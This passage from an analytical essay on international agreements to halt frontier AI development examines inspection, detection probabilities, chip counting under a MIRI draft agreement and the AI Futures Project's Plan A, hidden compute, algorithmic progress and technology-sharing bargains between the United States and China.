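The clause could also make mistaken attacks more likely by making them seem more legitimate. If it reduced the diplomatic backlash against an attack and so lowered *C* from 20 to 15, A's threshold would fall from 40% to 30%. The United States and Britain, for example, justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq by pointing to its breaches of United Nations disarmament resolutions, although UN inspectors had not found the suspected weapons and wanted more time. Iraq had obstructed inspectors for years, so the accusation had some basis, but the resolutions also gave legal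 cover to a war that American leaders wanted partly for other reasons.

The right to attack would probably matter most against third countries. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to be strong enough to bring other developers into the agreement or suppress their work. But both countries would sit on the council that governs the agreement, and neither could bomb the other's data centres without risking nuclear war. Each might reasonably doubt that the other would ever use this right against it. The agreement would have to rely mostly on its milder penalties to restrain these two countries.

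Requiring independent confirmation would make the clause harder to abuse. Suppose A thinks there is a 30% chance that B has breached the agreement, and a panel would confirm 90% of real breaches and 5% of false accusations. A confirmation would raise that chance to 89%, so about one authorised attack in nine would hit an innocent state, compared with seven in ten if A attacked on its original suspicion. But the panel would need time to investigate, and A might attack before it reported if A believed that B was only weeks from superintelligence.

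## What inspection can and cannot assure

A panel that judges accusations needs evidence. Under an agreed halt, most of it would have to come from inspection by people who visit data centres, devices attached to chips, or satellites. No inspection catches every breach, so the two sides have to decide together how likely inspection must be to catch one.

### How much detection is enough

Suppose B would gain G from a breach that nobody noticed in time, and would lose K if A caught it in time. If the chance of timely detection is *t*, the breach is worth (1 − *t*)G − *t*K to B on average. B does at least as well by complying when

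*t* ≥ G / (G + K).

If B's gain from a breach (G) is 10 and the penalty for being caught (K) is 30, inspectors need only a 25% chance of catching the breach to deter it. If the breach might give B superintelligence, so that G is 100, they need a 77% chance with the same penalty. Raising the penalty to 300 would lower the required chance to 25%, but it is hard to think of a penalty that large that A would dare to impose on a nuclear power.

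The longer a secret project runs, the more likely inspectors are to find it. If they have a 5% chance of finding a project each month, they will catch 14% of projects that take three months and 46% of those that take a year. The chance reaches 77% only for projects that take 29 months. Anything that slows a cheat down, such as a limit on how many chips anyone may keep in one unmonitored place, therefore helps as much as better inspection.

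Detection has to come before the model is finished, because a trained model is a file that its owner can copy onto a few storage drives and hide anywhere. Inspectors who arrive a week late may seize the computers and never know whether they have found every copy. A state with superintelligence might also be too strong to punish. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that discovery at that stage provides "information, not a warning". Late discovery can still deter small breaches, because a state that has trained a model slightly above the limit gains little from it and remains as open to sanctions as before.

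A also has to believe that the inspections work. B may comply because it knows it would probably be caught, while A suspects that B has found a way round the inspectors. A's confidence could then stay below the level it requires, and A might race against a rival that the inspections had deterred.

### What inspectors learn besides compliance

More access would help with both problems, but it may also reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a later crisis or war. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman made this tradeoff central to their explanation in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). An agreement is possible only if some level of access lets a state judge whether its rival is complying without revealing more than the rival can tolerate, and for some weapons no such level exists.

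A full list of B's data centres would also give A a list of targets. In the starting case for a preventive attack, A would attack only if it was more than 40% sure that B had a threatening project. If inspection reports raised the chance of a successful attack from 50% to 80%, that threshold would fall to 25%. Inspections that found nothing would normally lower A's suspicion too, so B might be safer on balance. But B has to consider that A will still have the list when the agreement ends.

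Inspectors would also learn industrial secrets. To check that a training run stayed below a limit, they might ask how many chips B has, how it connects them, how heavily it uses them and what it computes with them. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, points out that the answers could show how quickly B can mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work and how its best laboratory organises research.

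The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (2023), by Vaynman and fellow political scientist Tristan Volpe, covers how easily an outsider can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and how far the technology is integrated into civilian life. If the uses are hard to distinguish, inspectors must look closely, and if the technology is used throughout the economy, a close look exposes a great deal that has nothing to do with weapons.

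Missiles in fixed silos are easy to identify and stand apart from civilian industry, so satellites can do much of the monitoring. Biotechnology is far harder to inspect because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of legitimate trade secrets. This helps to explain why the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspection system, although negotiations on one also failed over commercial confidentiality, defence research and export controls.

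Vaynman and Volpe describe a "dead zone" for arms control, where a technology's military uses are hard to distinguish from its civilian ones and it is deeply integrated into both sectors. AI models seem to fall into it. The machines that train them are a better prospect for arms control, because a cluster of thousands of chips is a large industrial installation that needs power, cooling and parts from a few suppliers. But it is still hard to tell from outside what the cluster is computing.

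An agreement could require states to register every large cluster, so that an unregistered one would be a breach whatever its purpose. A would then only need to show that the computers were inside the mountain, without having to establish whether they were training a model or forecasting the weather.

Vaynman and Volpe have also proposed a cartel, in which the leading powers jointly limit who else can obtain the technology. Its members can monitor sales instead of laboratories, so they have less to reveal to each other. But a cartel mainly restrains outsiders, so the United States and China could keep advanced chips from everyone else and still race each other using their own.

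### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. They also disagreed on other matters, including how the inspections would work, but the number of inspections became the symbol of the dispute. A visit could settle whether a tremor was a test or an earthquake, but it was also a chance to spy. Daley describes both figures, neither of which came from a seismologist, as political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept.

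An example shows why science could not settle how many inspections were needed. Suppose 20 tremors a year remain unexplained and inspectors choose at random which ones to visit. If one of the 20 is a secret test, three inspections have a 15% chance of finding it and seven have a 35% chance. Under the first set of payoffs above, deterrence requires a 25% chance of detection, so seven inspections would be enough and three would not. But if a useful test programme needs five explosions a year, three inspections have a 60% chance of catching at least one. The right number of inspections therefore depends on how many tests a cheat needs, which depends on weapons design and the rival's ambitions. An AI developer might need only one big training run, which is closer to the single-test case, where cheating is harder to catch.

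Opponents of the ban could also point out that a state might hide a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, which muffles the tremor. Estimates of how well this would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces the digging would leave. Opponents assumed the conditions most favorable to a cheater, while supporters stressed the difficulty of cheating and the consequences of being caught. Daley, drawing on a history by Nancy Gallagher, expects the same dispute over any limit on compute.

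Daley mainly argues that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. Suppose B hands over enough data to give A a 60% chance of catching a breach, and A's government accepts this. New AI tools would raise the chance to 75% with the same data. They would also let A work out B's research timetable from its patterns of chip use, so B shares less data and the chance falls to 50%. Opponents of the agreement in A then say that 60% was never enough and demand access that would give 80%. B takes the demand as proof that A wants to spy.

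Daley describes a danger but offers no evidence of how often it occurs. Some inspected agreements have lasted. The START treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons held for decades before their suspension in 2023 and expiry in 2026, though they dealt mostly with weapons that are easy to distinguish. The argument also applies only where both governments already want an agreement. Daley's example is milder than a halt, since it would require the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance but would not cap them.

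Daley's remedies are meant to slow the cycle. Inspection devices should report whether a site complies and as little else as possible, and the inspected state should be able to check what the devices collected. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leaks of other information in six narrow tasks, but not in a whole system that a hostile government is trying to exploit. The two sides could also work together to test methods of cheating before they negotiate. Scientists did this for nuclear tests and produced ideas that a later treaty used, but it took them two decades.

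### Two plans for counting chips

Detailed proposals for AI now exist, and two of them take nearly opposite views of what should happen once the chips are under control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement of November 2025 would impose a halt that could last for decades. The other proposal is Plan A, which Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues published in July 2026 as *AI 2040*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. It is written as a story in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040.

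| | Draft agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| **Main limit** | No training run above 10²⁴ operations | A ceiling on AI capability, which both countries raise together |
| **What inspectors count** | All clusters larger than 16 H100 chips, and new chips as factories make them | Nearly all existing AI chips and all new ones |
| **What they check** | Whether chips are training models, and by what methods | What each country's audited data centres are doing |
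| **Research on better AI** | Banned if it leads towards superintelligence | Published for everyone to see |
| **If the deal breaks down** | Sanctions, then disruption of the offender's project | Each side can destroy the other's compute |

Both groups use the H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, as a unit for measuring other chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Scher and colleagues would require approval and monitoring for any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. Further training of a model that existed before the agreement would have a stricter limit of 10²³ operations. To find the chips, governments would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, power consumption, whistleblowers, spies and challenge inspections (visits to suspicious sites). At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant features in the chips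 might handle some of the monitoring.

The draft could also expose forbidden research indirectly. It would allow only approved methods in medium-sized training runs, so an unfamiliar method in one of them would suggest secret research. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work, so interviewing them is practical.

Under the draft, a council that includes the United States and China would approve challenge inspections, and its proactive decisions would require consensus. If the consensus rule applied to challenge inspections, China could block one on its own territory. The United States would then have to rely on its own satellites and spies, which the draft protects, and on what it could infer from China's refusal.

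Plan A begins with the supply of chips. The two governments would tell the few companies that design and make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author also wrote some of the plan's text. The governments would also trace existing chips through customer records and move them to data centres that the other side could audit. The forecasters expect this tracing to find 98.5% of them.

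Big data centres are hard to hide, and Epoch AI already finds and measures them using satellite images, building permits and company statements. Small shipments of chips are harder to detect, and smuggling leaves gaps in the records. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through universities and South-East Asian middlemen in September 2026.

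### How large a hidden project could be

Even 1.5% of the world's chips is a large number. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, an earlier projection by the same group, expected the equivalent of 100 million H100s by December 2027, so the missing share would be 1.5 million. If the total kept growing by a factor of 2.25 a year, as in the forecast, a deal at the end of 2028 would leave about 3.4 million unaccounted for.

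These are upper limits for one cheating country, because some of the missing chips would belong to other countries or to nobody in particular. The Astral Codex Ten summary applies the 98.5% figure to the world's chips in one passage and to China's in another. If the figure applies to China's chips, and China had a tenth of the world total, the hidden stock at the end of 2027 would be 150,000 chips.

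Running at 40% of their top speed, 1.5 million H100 chips could complete 10²⁶ operations in two days, which is a hundred times the draft agreement's limit for a single training run. With 150,000 chips, it would take under three weeks. A cheating party would first have to bring the chips together, though, and 1.5 million of them might use two gigawatts with their cooling, about as much as two large nuclear reactors produce. It could scatter them to avoid notice, but they would then work together less well.

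The AI Futures Project nevertheless calculates that the hidden chips would need more than a decade to produce a runaway improvement in AI and a decisive advantage. Developing a much better model requires compute for thousands of experiments as well as for training, and the hidden project would have only a small fraction of what the audited data centres had. That fraction would also shrink over time. If the declared stock kept growing by a factor of 2.25 a year and the cheat got no new chips, its share would fall from 1.5% to about 0.03% in five years.

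The draft agreement can tolerate fewer hidden chips because its limit is so low. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as their share of the total. A cluster of 16 H100s running at 40% of top speed would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A hidden cluster of 320, costing about $10 million at 2025 prices, could do it in three months. No tracking system could be guaranteed to find every group of 320 chips among 100 million.

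But a breach of that size would not produce superintelligence. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations to train as the draft would allow. A low limit gives inspectors time, since a cheat would have to exceed it many times over to become dangerous. It also makes technical breaches more likely, and each one discovered would cause more suspicion than its potential harm justified.

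Under either plan, a country that broke the agreement openly could move faster than one that cheated in secret. Scher and colleagues admit that a country that defied their agreement might build superintelligence quickly, because the chips would still exist. Scrapping the chips and the factories would extend the time needed to a decade or more, but it would also end the safe uses of AI that they want to keep. Plan A addresses the risk of open defiance with "mutually assured compute destruction", which gives a state less to gain from leaving.

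### When the count stops mattering

Both plans count chips because chips can be counted, but the most serious technical objection is that the number needed for a dangerous model keeps falling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, 16 chips could train a model in about ten weeks that is as capable as one they would need five years to train today. After five years, 1.5 million hidden chips could do the work that 365 million do today.

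Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven. Daley notes that capability can also grow without a new training run, when a model spends more computing on each answer. An inspector who had found every chip could then certify that a state was complying while its AI passed the level of capability the limit was meant to prevent.

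This is why the draft bans research, with stated reluctance. Plan A is also meant to hold back more efficient methods, mainly by letting progress come from additional compute, which a hidden project can't get. But it calls for companies to publish their research, so a secret laboratory would learn of a breakthrough as soon as anyone else did. The estimate of more than a decade therefore depends on the assumption that few such breakthroughs occur.

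In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that Plan A would fail because researchers could discover and publish a method efficient enough to run on modest hardware. This reader wanted to restrict publication and station Chinese officials in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. Another replied that both governments would then know the efficient method, and either could run it in secret. The AI Futures Project answered that the plan does try to slow such discoveries, but that limits on what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe.

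Keeping research secret withholds discoveries from third parties but not from the two states most able to use them, while open research shows everyone what is being discovered but also lets everyone use it. Inspecting chips can probably support a halt for some years, but it becomes less effective every year that research continues, and nobody can predict when it will stop being enough.

### Inspectors before instruments

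The monitoring tools that both plans would use are not yet usable. Astral Codex Ten puts the technology for Plan A one to two years away. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey of the field dated 1 December 2026, concludes that the tools aren't ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting data centres down and watching them with inspectors and satellites. David claims no special expertise, but the point is sensible, because it is much easier to confirm that a building is idle than to confirm that it is serving customers and not training a model. Better tools would let the data centres reopen, so countries would give up far less by joining an agreement.

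Even within one company, it is difficult to verify how chips are used. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026), who also co-wrote Plan A, propose that companies record every hour of chip use and publish how much goes into making AI more capable. In their example, a limit would cut that share from 66% of a company's compute to 20%. They think their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a real limit would give companies strong reasons to disguise their work. With additional measures, they expect to keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reported 20% might be using 26%. That error would be tolerable for a slowdown, but it would make the method useless for verifying a ban, where the permitted amount is zero.

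In November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper on what the two countries could and could not verify. They argue that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two governments can cooperate. Joint papers are much easier to arrange than joint inspections, but Daley's remedy of testing methods before negotiating would have to start with work like this.

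### Who keeps the lead

Even perfect inspection would not settle what balance of power an agreement should protect. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their agreement. Plan A would go further and let dozens of companies around the world catch up. The Astral Codex Ten summary predicts that China would accept partly because it is losing the race, so that "an enforced tie would be in their favor". That same tie could give an American president a reason to refuse.

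Freezing each side's chips at their present number would preserve the American lead and make China more suspicious about the purpose of a halt. Daley thinks monitoring is most plausible when neither side expects a temporary lead to become permanent. If a lead could become permanent, the leading state would see no point in warning its rival of its progress, even though the rival would welcome the warning.

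Distrust over the lead also affects how each side interprets the chip count. Scher and colleagues predict that China and the United States will each assume the other is hiding chips. The number of chips a state declares on the first day is the hardest to check, because inspectors have no earlier count to compare it with. A state that expected to lose its lead under the agreement would have the strongest motive to hide chips.

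### Sharing the technology instead

In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager consider having the leader share its technology so that the laggard has no need to race, instead of relying on inspectors to prevent a race. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not using it to make bombs.

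Suppose a technology is worth 100 and the leader would win a race for it 80% of the time. Because both sides would be rushing, the race has a 30% chance of ending in a disaster that leaves them both with nothing. The leader can expect 56 from racing and the laggard 14. If the laggard stays out, the leader can work carefully and get the full 100. If the leader then gives the laggard any share between 14 and 44, both are better off than if they had raced. The laggard complies because it is getting something it wants, so even a mediocre inspection system might be enough.

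A bargain is worthwhile only because the race is dangerous. Without the risk of disaster, the leader could expect 80 percent of the prize and the laggard the other 20, so the leader would gain nothing by sharing. Two governments that disagree about the danger may therefore disagree about whether there is anything to negotiate.

It also fails between rivals who care only about who is ahead. If each side counts the other's gains as its own losses, the race is worth 42 to the leader (56 minus 14) and −42 to the laggard. Any division of the 100 that is better than this for one side is worse for the other. Bessent's warnings about China suggest that some American officials see the race roughly this way.

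The shared technology may also help the laggard to race. If it raised the laggard's chance of winning from 20% to 70%, racing would be worth 49 to the laggard, more than the leader's maximum offer of 44. The leader can avoid this by sharing products and income but withholding the methods, but the laggard would then depend on a rival's promise to keep sharing. Plan A would publish the methods, which makes its audited data centres more necessary, because a laggard would then need only the compute to pull ahead.
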